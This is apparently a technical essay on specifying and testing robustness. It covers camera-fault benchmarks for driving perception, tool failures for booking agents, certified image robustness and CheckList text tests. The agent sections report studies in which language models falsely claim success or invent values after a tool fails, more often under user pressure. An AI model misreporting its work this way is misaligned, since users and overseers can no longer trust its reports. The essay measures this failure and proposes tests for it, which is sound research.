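| Event | Extended RoboBEV | RESBev |
|---|---|---|
| Camera crash | 2, 4 or 5 cameras dropped | 1, 2 or 4 cameras set to the minimum pixel value |
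| Lost frames | Each camera drops out with probability 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6 | 1, 2 or 3 cameras show a picture from another camera |

The RoboBEV rule for lost frames doesn't limit how many cameras fail at once or for how long. At the hardest setting, all six pictures are missing in about a third of time steps, and a camera that drops out stays out for six steps on average. The RESBev rule fixes the number of cameras affected, but it supplies a sharp picture of the wrong side of the road, which looks normal and is harder for software to detect than RoboBEV's black image. A model's score for "lost frames" under one rule is therefore a poor guide to its score under the other.

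RESBev predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, then corrects the prediction using the current camera images. The table shows how well four networks marked vehicles on the map during a camera crash, without and with RESBev. The score is intersection over union, in percent.

| Network | No fault | 1 camera dark | 2 dark | 4 dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 / 33.3 | 14.2 / 28.4 | 10.4 / 28.3 | 5.6 / 28.3 |
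| SimpleBEV | 55.7 / 55.9 | 23.9 / 33.7 | 16.9 / 33.7 | 11.2 / 33.8 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 / 43.1 | 19.5 / 31.7 | 13.5 / 31.6 | 7.2 / 31.4 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 / 47.0 | 31.1 / 39.8 | 27.4 / 39.7 | 23.9 / 39.6 |

The improvement is large even though RESBev had not trained on camera crashes. On lost frames, which it had trained on, the average score over three severities rose from 17.7% to 33.7% for SimpleBEV and from 25.9% to 38.8% for BEVFormer. Zhuo and colleagues also corrupted 50 consecutive time steps, feeding each repaired map into the next prediction. With LSS, the score during camera crashes fell only from 28.3% to 27.8%, so errors hardly built up.

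However, the repaired scores barely depend on how many cameras are dark. This suggests that the map comes mostly from the prediction rather than from the working cameras. If one dark camera hid only the vehicles in its own view, and vehicles were spread evenly around the car, SimpleBEV would still score at least 46%. It scores 33.7% with RESBev and 23.9% without, so losing one camera also damages the map in directions that the other five can see.

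A prediction from earlier frames also cannot contain a car that was absent from those frames. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the current pictures to add such a car, but no current picture shows a car that appears only in the dark camera's view. An average over all vehicles can hide this failure, so the test set should include vehicles that first appear during the loss, in the area that only the dark camera covers.

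Benchmark severities are also a poor basis for a product's perturbation bounds. Xie and colleagues chose theirs to avoid very large drops in performance, because such drops would make networks hard to compare. When they later simulated the failure of a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, they kept the points within 45 degrees of straight ahead because networks performed so badly without any lidar data. A specification for a car has to include total lidar failure if it can happen, even if the network performs very badly.

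### One requirement and its tests

A bounded requirement for the car could read as follows:

> While the car is driving, any one of its six cameras may return black frames for up to two seconds. The system must report the loss, treat the area that only this camera covers as unknown, and keep detecting vehicles in the other five views. If the picture has not returned after two seconds, the car must begin a safe stop or hand over to the driver.

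Suppose the testers choose camera losses lasting 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, on motorways, country roads and city streets. Six cameras, four durations and three road types make 72 combinations, and the testers can run them all. If the cameras take ten pictures per second, they can also test every duration from 1 to 20 frames, which makes 360 combinations. Testers can't list every value in the earlier brightness range, so they can only sample it or attempt a proof.

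The 72 cells never test the stop, because every loss ends within two seconds. Adding a three-second loss for each camera and road type takes 18 more cells. The list also omits the traffic around the car when the fault begins, so each cell needs many starting moments. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 failure-free runs per cell, or 4,248 runs for the original 72 cells.

Allowing two cameras to fail together adds 15 possible pairs. With the same durations and road types, these pairs add 180 cells, for a total of 252. This total assumes both cameras fail and recover together. If the failures start together but each can have any of the four durations, the pairs alone need 720 cells, and different starting times would add more.

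Whether pairs of camera losses are worth testing depends on what causes them. Suppose each camera goes dark for two seconds once every 100 hours, independently of the others. Some camera then fails about every 17 hours, but two losses overlap only about once every 600,000 hours. A shared cause can make overlaps far more common. If three cameras use the same power supply, one fault disables all three, and a test limited to two simultaneous losses would miss that event. The wiring diagram is therefore more useful than the list of pairs for choosing the "meaningful combinations" that ISO requires.

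One fault can also cause another. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, so that the crack and the condensation distort the picture together. The benchmark *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) disturbs one sensor at a time and leaves correlated failures like these to future versions.

### Tools that time out or return errors

The same method works for an agent. Suppose a travel-booking agent has four tools, which search for flights, hold a seat, confirm a booking and fetch the itinerary. Any one tool may time out, return an error or return incomplete data, and the failure may last for one call, three calls in a row or every call. This makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. If two tools may also fail together, for the same number of calls but not necessarily in the same way, the six pairs add 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 cells.

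How an agent should respond to a tool failure depends on which call failed and whether the failure persists. The agent can safely repeat a search that times out once. A booking confirmation that times out may have gone through, so the agent should check the itinerary before retrying, which could book a second seat. If a tool fails on every call, retrying cannot help, and the agent has to report that it could not finish. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore defines each fault by its probability, its effect and whether a retry can succeed.

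Gupta ran 1,280 episodes in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Success was judged by the final state of the records, such as whether a reservation was confirmed for the right passenger. At a medium fault level, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), while one that reviews its own failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The 13.6-point difference has a standard error of about 8.7 points, so it may be due to chance.

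Unlike a camera, a tool can fail only when the agent calls it, so the agent's decisions affect how many faults it encounters. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies a fault probability to each tool step. At 20% per step, a five-step task has a 67% chance of at least one fault. A specification should state whether its rate applies to each call or each task, and a report should count the runs in which the fault occurred.

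Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, show how much this count matters. They placed a fault injector between agents and tools that communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for tool calls. They tested two models in three agent programs on 25 tasks under three conditions, with three repetitions, for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. No fault occurred in 12.2% of the runs meant to contain faults, and excluding those runs increased the drop from 60% to 67%. In some of them, the agent never called a tool. One agent answered a unit-conversion task from memory and scored 9.3 for completion.

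The 120-billion-parameter model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Over 90% of each model's runs with faults still finished, so a test that checked only whether runs finished would have missed most of the damage.

### Failures that look like success

Timeouts and error messages at least show the agent that something went wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026) compares five agents on twelve types of fault. The agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of ten tests for each fault in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each fault in the quality of the returned data.

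*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolates this difference by forcing a model to call a tool that never returns a usable value. The correct response is to report the failure. The benchmark has 1,024 items, and the main analysis uses the 688 requests for something the tool is supposed to provide. A response counts as dishonest if it states an unsupported value or invents a reason for withholding one.

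With a typical operator's prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error or a timeout. When the tool reported success but blanked out the value, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted values, 8.1% for empty results and 3.5% for results cut off before the value. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer reduced the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. But every tool in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would also have done well.

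A tool can falsely report that an action succeeded, just as it can return a false value. In one test from *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the airline's system leaves a reservation unchanged but reports to the agent that the update succeeded. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. *SSCBench* counts a fault as triggered only once the false information reaches the agent, and records whether the agent receives contrary evidence before using that information.

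The 1,191 faulted runs cover four kinds of fault. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of the 44. In the other 27, it appeared afterward, for example once the agent had told the customer that the flight had changed. In those 27 runs, the agent may have failed to check in time, but it did not ignore evidence it had. A specification can make this testable by requiring the agent to read the reservation again before it confirms a change.

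### Logged incidents and injected faults

Logs from real use show which faults occur, but they rarely contain enough examples of each. Public driving data are even more limited. Possenti and colleagues note that they mostly cover weather and contain few hardware or software faults.

Logs also over-represent some faults. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in 1,774 open-source projects. Of the usable failures, 91.3% were permanent, 0.75% were *transient* (they passed without a repair), and the rest were intermittent. People are more likely to report a tool that stays broken than one that works on the second attempt, so these shares do not show how often each fault happens in use. In the experiment, only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, too few to show how agents handle brief failures.

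Testers can inject as many brief failures as they need. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues has 94 routines for cameras, lidar and radar, with four severities, and it labels each faulty frame. A tester can therefore measure how many frames pass before a system detects a fault. But the routines imitate the symptoms of faults, and may do so too cleanly. An injected blackout can start exactly between two frames and have correct timestamps, whereas a loose connector might cause flicker, torn images and delays in the other cameras. A detector tuned to completely black frames could miss all three of these symptoms.

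Testers can use logs to choose the faults and their durations, then inject the faults to get results for each combination. To check whether the injected faults are realistic enough, they can also disconnect cameras on a test track and compare the results with those from injection.

### A pass mark when the right response is to stop

A system that carries on when it should stop can have a higher average accuracy than one that stops correctly. Suppose a test has 1,000 moments, and the system should stop in 100 of them because a camera has been dark for more than two seconds. System A never stops. It is right in 95% of the 900 ordinary moments and guesses right in 40% of the 100 camera-loss moments, for an average of 89.5%. System B is right in 94% of the ordinary moments and stops in all 100 camera-loss moments. If a stop counts as a wrong answer, B averages 84.6% and ranks below A.

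Leaving the stops out of the average gives B 94%, but it also raises the score of a car that stops whenever the camera flickers. The specification therefore needs separate pass marks for missed stops, needless stops, and accuracy while the system should keep driving. It should also limit how long a stop or handover takes and define where the car may stop, since stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

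Agent scores have the same problem. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent that reported a permanently broken tool could lose points for not completing the task. Part of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 may therefore come from tasks that no agent could have finished with the tools available.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) score what a model reports after a tool fails. They gave six models 100 tasks that a visible tool failure had made impossible to complete, and people judged 3,600 responses. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. This fell to 9.3% when the prompt asked for openness about failures, and to 0.8% when it required separate entries for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 34.0% to 3.0% and then to zero across the same three prompts.

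These models misreported visible failures, whereas the model Sethi and colleagues tested reported visible errors honestly. Pressure from the user probably explains much of the difference. In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, false claims reached 85.0% on tasks that demanded a choice between fixed answers, but were near zero on neutral requests. A requirement to report failure should therefore include tests in which the user insists on an answer.

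An agent could avoid false claims by refusing every task, so Zhu and colleagues also recorded whether each response offered useful help, such as asking the user to upload a missing file again. The share of responses offering such help rose from 74.9% with the ordinary prompt to 98.8% with the four entries. They had no matching tasks with working tools, so they could not measure how often the stricter prompt would make an agent report a failure that had not happened. Running each task once with the fault and once without it would measure how often an agent fails to stop when it should and how often it stops needlessly.

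## Changes to the content of an image

No simple formula turns a photograph of a clean sign into one of a snowy sign, because where the snow settles depends on the wind and the shape of the sign. Putting the sign in front of a different building changes most of the pixels, by amounts that depend on the new building. Turning a parked car by 20 degrees reveals a side that the original photograph doesn't show. Even thickening the strokes of a handwritten digit changes different pixels in every image. A distance bound can't replace a formula, because a bound wide enough to allow a new background also allows a different object.

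Testers replace the formula in two main ways. They can list the features that may change and have an image editor change them. Or they can train a *generative model*, a network that produces images, and limit the internal variables that control its output.

### A list of features and an image editor

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, SeFaR, that takes the first route. Each test starts from a requirement with a *precondition*, which describes the image, and a *postcondition*, which describes the correct output. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the car must not accelerate. The network should still meet the requirement after any edit to a feature the precondition does not depend on, such as the colour of the vehicle.

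An expert arranges these features in trees, which together form the tool's *ontology*. One tree divides the vehicle in front into type and colour, and type into truck, bus or sedan. The notation distinguishes features that can occur together from those that exclude each other, and a placeholder leaves room for features that nobody has listed. The search then works down the trees:

1. Take 100 images on which the network meets the requirement, and choose a broad feature such as the vehicle in front.
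2. Instruct an image-editing model in words to change only that feature, ten times per image.
3. Run the network on the 1,000 edited images and keep those that violate the postcondition.
4. Have a *vision-language model*, which relates images to text, describe how each failing image differs from its original, and group similar descriptions such as "blue" and "dark blue".
5. Edit the most common differences separately in the next round.

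Step 4 can add features that the expert left out. In the driving example it added teal, which was not in the colour tree.

The driving network, trained on data from a simulator, violated the requirement in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead turned green, 11.3% when it turned blue and 10.5% when it became a truck. A network that finds big rocks in photographs from Mars failed 2.4% of tests with a dust storm and none with strong winds or sun glare. New backgrounds caused far more failures. Under the requirement not to steer left from the leftmost lane, the driving network failed about 90% of tests with a new background, compared with 29.1% when only the lighting changed.

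Some of the background failures may come from the editing itself, since the editor can alter the texture of the whole picture. As a control, the tester could ask the editor to repaint the original background and count how often the network fails on the repainted images.

Across all tests, 16.3% revealed a failure. This overstates how fragile the networks are, because the average leaves out combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures in the first round. The edits can also break the precondition, for instance by removing the vehicle ahead. Separate checking models found the precondition intact in 93.4% of edited images. If all the other images had counted as failures, they would make up about 40% of the failures, but the true share is probably lower. On the driving images, the checkers found the precondition intact in 91.3%, but they are only 94.5% accurate, and the precondition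 still held in the samples that Mozumder and colleagues inspected from the worst-scoring groups.

### Learning a perturbation set from pairs

An edited image can reveal a failure, but a list of edits does not define a set that an algorithm can search or a proof can cover. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learned such a set using only pairs of images, x and x̃, where x̃ is a changed version of x.

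Their model, a *conditional variational autoencoder*, consists of three networks. The encoder receives both images and condenses the change into a list of numbers z, the *latent variable*. The decoder g receives the original and z, and tries to reproduce the changed image. The third network, called the prior, receives only the original and predicts which values of z are typical. Training makes the reproduction more accurate while keeping z close to the prior's prediction. The perturbation set is then

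P(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

where ‖z‖ is the distance from the prior's prediction, in standard deviations. Wong and Kolter define two properties that such a set should have:

- *Necessary subset*: for a real pair, the set contains an image within a small distance δ of x̃.
- *Sufficient likelihood*: random draws from the set give x̃ at least a stated likelihood.

A worst-case test needs the first property, so that the set doesn't miss real changes. An average-case test also needs the second, so that real changes get enough weight. Wong and Kolter prove that a sufficiently well-trained model has both. But neither property limits what else the set contains, and their proof doesn't rule out that a model with a tiny average error produces a very wrong image at some nearby value of z.

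Wong and Kolter set ε to the largest ‖z‖ among held-out validation pairs. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images this gave 28, although three quarters of the images were within 10.2. A few unusual pairs can therefore make the perturbation set much larger than it needs to be to cover most of the data. They accept this because a set that is too large is generally safer against an attacker than one that is too small.

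The corruption experiment used 12 of the blur, weather and digital corruptions described earlier, all at the highest severity. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two columns give accuracy on the most damaging image that a gradient search found within each radius.

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Worst found, radius 3.9 | Worst found, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
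| On the corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Adversarial, within the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on the learned set beat training on the corrupted images themselves. It also scored 89.9% against 85.0% on three corruptions that neither method had used.

However, the radius is hard to interpret. A set with a radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog and snow. Increasing the radius therefore adds new kinds of corruption, and passing a test at a radius of 3.9 doesn't show that a system is robust to fog. A specification that uses a learned set should list the real changes that fall within its radius.

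A second experiment used about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained on all the lighting conditions labelled 45.2% of pixels correctly, but only 27.1% under the worst lighting found in the full set. Adversarial training changed these figures to 41.7% and 35.4%. At the full radius, the search had begun to find lighting with shadows dark enough to hide the objects, and failing to recognise a hidden material is little evidence of a fault in the network.

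### Randomized smoothing

A search can miss the worst image, so its result is not a guarantee. *Randomized smoothing* provides a guarantee for networks of any size by turning the network into a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the version of the guarantee that most later work uses in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

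Suppose a network labels 90% of the noisy copies of a stop sign photograph "stop". Altering the photograph shifts the distribution of noisy copies. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions largely overlap, so the share of copies labeled "stop" can change only a little.

The worst case is a network that answers "stop" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other, with the alteration pointing straight at the boundary. For 90% of normally distributed noise to fall on the "stop" side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away. The majority changes only when the photograph itself crosses the boundary. For a share p of correct votes and noise with standard deviation σ, the guaranteed radius is therefore

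R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible without more information about the network.

The tester has to estimate p from a finite number of votes and use a cautious lower limit. If 100 copies all agree and the accepted risk of error is 0.1%, that limit is 93.3%, and the radius cannot exceed 1.5σ. With 10,000 copies, the radius can reach 3.2σ. The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so a product that relies on the guarantee has to run the network many times for every image.

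On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct classification for 49% of images within an L2 radius of 0.5, and for 12% within a radius of 3. Even a radius of 3 is small compared with a change of content, since shifting one tall black-white edge by a pixel changes the image by an L2 distance of 25.9.

Wong and Kolter added the noise to z instead of the pixels, so that the radius applied to their learned set. At their highest noise level, they certified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 images within a radius of 3.9 and none within 10.2. One likely reason is that z has about 500 components. Noise with a standard deviation of 3.19 in each typically adds up to a distance of about 71, far outside the learned set's radius of 28. (The paper gives this distance as about 23, which would be right for a standard deviation of 1.)

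*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also smooths a generator's latent variables. For classifiers that first identify named concepts in an image, it adds a certificate based on randomly switching those concepts on or off.

### Noise shaped by similar images

Pairs are hard to collect. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without pairs or a generator. For each image, the method finds the 500 most similar images in the training set and calculates the directions in which they vary. It then adds noise only along those directions, with more noise along the directions in which the images vary more.

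If λ is the variance of the similar images along one direction, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σ√λ. Dividing the coordinate in each direction by √λ makes the noise equal in all directions, so the proof for ordinary smoothing applies unchanged. The certified region is an *ellipsoid*, a stretched ball that extends r√λ in each direction, where r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof holds for whatever ellipsoid the method calculates. Treating the ellipsoid as natural variation also requires assuming that the similar images are numerous and close, that they lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface, and that pixel distance measures similarity well. Niazi and colleagues consider the last assumption more natural for standardised collections, such as the celebrity portraits in CelebA, than for raw photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

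They tested a network that detects smiles on 100 of these portraits. At σ = 1, manifold smoothing certified 86% as correct and ordinary smoothing certified 45%, with the ordinary version simply outputting "no smile". But the noise in ordinary smoothing was more than six times as strong as in manifold smoothing, so they ran two fairer comparisons with noise of equal overall strength.

| Noise | Certified, σ = 0.5 | Certified, σ = 1 |
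|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full strength | 45% | 45% |
| All directions, equal overall strength | 80% | 47% |
| Only the similar images' directions, the same in each | 89% | 82% |
| Only those directions, scaled to the variance | 91% | 86% |

Most of the improvement comes from the weaker noise at σ = 0.5 and from the choice of directions at σ = 1, where scaling the noise to the variance adds only four images out of 100.

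These percentages count every correct image with a certificate, however small the certified region. At σ = 1, the average r was about 1.16, which allows a change of 1.16 standard deviations in one direction, or of about 0.05 in each of the 500 directions at once. Real photographs differ in many directions at once, and any two of the 500 similar images are about 32 apart on this scale. The certified region can therefore contain at most one of the photographs used to shape it. It also has no thickness in the other 150,000 or so directions, so sensor noise would put a new photograph outside it. The noisy copies are typically about 22 away from the original, so the voting result is better evidence of average-case robustness to realistic changes than of a guarantee against them.

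Another limitation is that the certificate assumes the noise keeps the shape calculated for the original image. A deployed system receives only the changed image, so it would look up a different set of 500 images and use noise of a different shape. The certificate does not cover the resulting vote. Niazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that noise that varies with the input can invalidate a guarantee unless it varies slowly.

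### Naming the change in words

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid collecting images for each change. The models they study turn both images and text into vectors (*embeddings*) and give an image the label whose text embedding is most similar. Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in this space. Rotating the image's embedding within the plane represents making the dumpling more triangular, and a formula gives the exact points at which the label changes. In one example, the label stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the range and then became "samosa".

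The calculation is exact for the embeddings, but a rotated embedding may not correspond to any photograph. Yang and colleagues appropriately check their results against synthetic and real images. The 77% still has no physical unit, so a buyer cannot use it to measure how triangular a dumpling may be.

### Real changes left out, impossible ones let in

Each of these guarantees covers only the set of images that a model can represent. That set may omit changes that occur in reality, so a classifier can pass the test and then fail in use. It may also include images that could never occur or that no longer show the object, so a good classifier can fail the test.

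The tester can look for omissions from the set by using real pairs that the developer kept out of training and searching the set for the closest match to each changed image. Wong and Kolter did this for new photographs, but with the same 12 corruptions as in training. A stricter test would hold out whole conditions, such as every pair with wet snow. Even when the match is close, the tester should run the classifier on both images, because the guarantee covers the generated match and the classifier may classify the real photograph differently.

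Pairs can't show whether the set contains impossible images, since it can contain any number of them alongside the good ones, so people have to inspect the images. How often images keep their label varies even between objects in the same collection. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports that, with modern image generators, over 86% of the misclassified test images based on pizzas still showed a pizza, but nearly half of those based on teddy bears no longer showed a teddy bear.

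Human review becomes more important as classifiers improve. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier finding by Riccio and Tonella that failure-inducing images are more often invalid when the system under test is good. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 generated images are unrecognisable and every classifier gets them wrong. A classifier that also fails on 20% of the valid images has 240 failures, about a fifth of them invalid. If it fails on only 1% of the valid images, it has about 60 failures, more than four fifths of them invalid. Reviewers should therefore check all failures if they can, along with a random sample of passes and the images that a search picks from the edge of the set. Random draws rarely include anything like the dark shadows in the lighting experiment.

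Simulation can test for both problems because the tester knows the true set. For example, a simulator can render the same street with the sun at every elevation from 10 to 60 degrees. The tester can train a generator on some of these images, then check whether the generator's set includes the rest and whether it also produces shadows that no sun position would cast. Wong and Kolter ran a simple version with handwritten digits that a program had rotated, resized and moved within known limits. Their model matched held-out changes as closely when trained on one changed copy of each digit as when trained on unlimited copies. But Mozumder and colleagues point out that real failures often come from weather, terrain and lighting that simulators do not capture well, so a generator that passes in simulation still needs some real pairs.

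### What data each route needs

| Route | Data to collect | What the specification can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list and editor | Images that meet the requirement, a feature tree, a check on the precondition | Which features change, but hardly how much |
| Learned perturbation set | Many real pairs, plus separate pairs to set and check the radius | Distance in the latent space |
| Manifold smoothing | A large collection of similar, aligned images, without pairs | Standard deviations of variation among similar images |
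| Text prompts | Two prompts per change, plus images to check the result | Position between the two prompts |
| Simulator | Models of the objects and scenes, plus real images to check realism | Physical quantities such as sun elevation |

Only the simulator lets an engineer set bounds in units that can be measured on the road. For a sign classifier, a developer could use an editor to find which changes cause failures, then photograph or simulate the worst of them over a stated range. A learned set is worthwhile when image pairs are easy to collect, for example when a fixed camera records the same objects in every kind of light. The images in each pair must differ only in the change being modelled, because the generator learns every difference between them.

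### When the edit should change the answer

SeFaR keeps the expected response the same by excluding from its edits any features that matter to the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. If the editor turns the bus into a sedan, the rule no longer applies, so passing it is not an error.

A tester can instead make such an edit deliberately, to check that the network's label changes. For example, a NASA test rover is required to label a traffic cone in its path as a cone and a pedestrian as a pedestrian. If an edit replaces the cone with a person, the correct label becomes "pedestrian" and an unchanged label is a failure. The specification must state the new label before the test. It also needs a stricter check on the editor, because if the editor leaves the image unchanged, a test that expects the same label passes harmlessly,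 but a test that expects a new label records the network's correct answer as a failure.

Certifying that a model's label stays constant across a perturbation set doesn't suit these tests, just as it doesn't suit a set that contains both a 3 and an 8.

A specification for a gradual change needs two limits. It might require the sign classifier to keep its label while snow covers up to 30% of the symbol, to refuse above 60%, and allow either response in between. Testers can set these limits by asking people to read signs under increasing amounts of snow, then compare the limits with the point at which the classifier changes its answer. The same comparison would make the gyoza result useful. The model switches to "samosa" at 77% of the range, and whether that is a mistake depends on what people would call the dumpling at that point.

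## Changes to wording: from CheckList to language models

Software can edit a sentence far more easily than it can add snow to a photo of a sign, but the edit can also more easily change the correct answer. For example, adding "not" to "the food is good" reverses its meaning. A specification for text therefore has to define the permitted edits and the expected response to each with particular care.

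### Three kinds of test in CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software toolkit for testing language systems. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and whose columns are three kinds of test. The table gives an example of each kind, with the failure rate of Google's commercial sentiment analysis in November 2019.

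| Kind of test | Example | Counts as a failure if | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food" | The label is not negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Replace a place name in a tweet to an airline | The label changes and the probability shifts by more than 0.1 | 20.8% |
| Directional | Add "You are lame" to such a tweet | The sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

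*Minimum functionality tests* use simple sentences, usually generated from templates, whose labels are known. The template behind the first example has slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing. With five negations, six verbs and ten things, it produces 300 sentences, all negative. A language model can suggest words for each slot, and the tester removes the unsuitable ones.

*Invariance tests* apply a label-preserving edit, and *directional tests* apply an edit that should move the output in a known direction. Both are metamorphic tests, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets. ISO illustrates sensitivity testing with a similar directional test, in which the tester adds a positive phrase.

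The pass rules are lenient. A tweet whose label changes from positive to neutral still passes the invariance test if the probability falls only from 0.70 to 0.62. A model can pass the directional test in the table even if the insult has no effect on its output. A program that gave every tweet the same score would pass both tests, and only the minimum functionality tests would detect the problem.

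### What the tests found in 2020

Three commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Adding a random web address or user name changed up to 24.8% of their predictions, and swapping two neighbouring letters changed up to 10.4%.

Ordinary benchmarks had missed such problems. BERT, a research model, correctly classified 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the template sentences that ended in one. These figures are for models from 2019 and are weak evidence about current ones.

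Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps testers. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's product ran about 20 tests and found many previously unknown bugs, even though the product had already been tested and fixed many times. In a controlled study, 18 people each spent two hours testing a version of BERT that detects duplicate questions.

| Help given | Tests written per person | Cases per test | Significant bugs found |
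|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of capabilities, which is also the easiest part to copy. The groups had only six people each and wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study does not show how much the other two kinds of test contribute.

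### Why text has no natural small distance

Even a small edit can change what a text means, whereas a small enough change in pixel values cannot alter what a picture shows. The table shows pairs of questions from CheckList's duplicate-detection tests, with the failure rates of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on each kind of pair.

| Edit | Same meaning? | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "become more vocal" to "become more outspoken" | Yes | 22.8% | 39.2% |
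| "eat after 10pm" to "eat before 10pm" | No | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" to "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Yes | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" to "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | No | 97.4% | 100% |

A limit of one changed word would allow the second edit, even though it changes the meaning, and forbid the third, which preserves it. RoBERTa got almost every active-passive pair wrong. It classified pairs of the third kind as different questions and pairs of the fourth kind as duplicates, which suggests that it relied on the order of the names.

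The same edit can also have different expected responses. Changing a name in both of two duplicate questions should leave them duplicates, but changing it in only one should not. As with images, a more sophisticated distance measure would not avoid this problem.

### Typos, synonyms, paraphrases and prompt formats

A text specification usually lists permitted edits instead of setting a radius. How precisely it can do this depends on the kind of edit.

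| Edit | What the specification can limit | How the meaning can change |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Number of letter swaps, protected words | "united" becomes "untied" |
| Synonym | Number of replacements, permitted word list | "interest rate" becomes "curiosity rate" |
| Paraphrase | Number of versions, who or what writes them | The new version drops an "only" or "unless" |
| Prompt format | Exact list of separators, spacing, capitals and option labels | The options become 1 to 4, but the instruction still asks for a letter |

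Typos are the closest to a graded perturbation. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that the accuracy of two large open models fell fairly steadily as the number of typos in a prompt increased. Extra spaces and line breaks had little effect in any quantity, while quotation marks lowered accuracy more at higher counts. Whether a synonym works depends on context, so CheckList can combine a synonym dictionary with a language model that suggests words that fit the sentence.

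Paraphrases are the hardest wording changes to bound, because a good one may share few words with the original. When a language model writes them, as in *Brittlebench*, it may tidy up the language and make the question easier. A specification meant to cover real users should therefore include paraphrases written by people, even clumsy ones.

### What invalid edits do to a failure rate

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edits that should preserve the answer, but 100 of them change it. On the 900 valid edits, the model fails 90 times, a true failure rate of 10%. On the 100 invalid edits, it correctly changes its answer 95 times, and the test counts all 95 as failures. It therefore reports 185 failures in 1,000, or 18.5%. In general,

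measured failure rate = (1 − q)·f + q·c

where q is the share of invalid edits, f is the failure rate on valid edits, and c is the share of invalid edits on which the model changes its answer.

The error can also reverse a ranking. A second model that also fails on 10% of valid edits, but detects only 40 of the 100 changes in meaning, would have a measured failure rate of 13%. It would rank above the first model because it detects fewer of those changes.

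To correct the result, the tester has to remove invalid edits from both the failures and the total. Removing only the 95 false failures would give 90 in 1,000, or 9%, which is slightly too low.

### DecisionRobust: attack success before and after a label check

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a check matters. It tested *decision models*, which return a choice, a probability or a score instead of written text. Businesses can use these models to filter spam or route customer requests.

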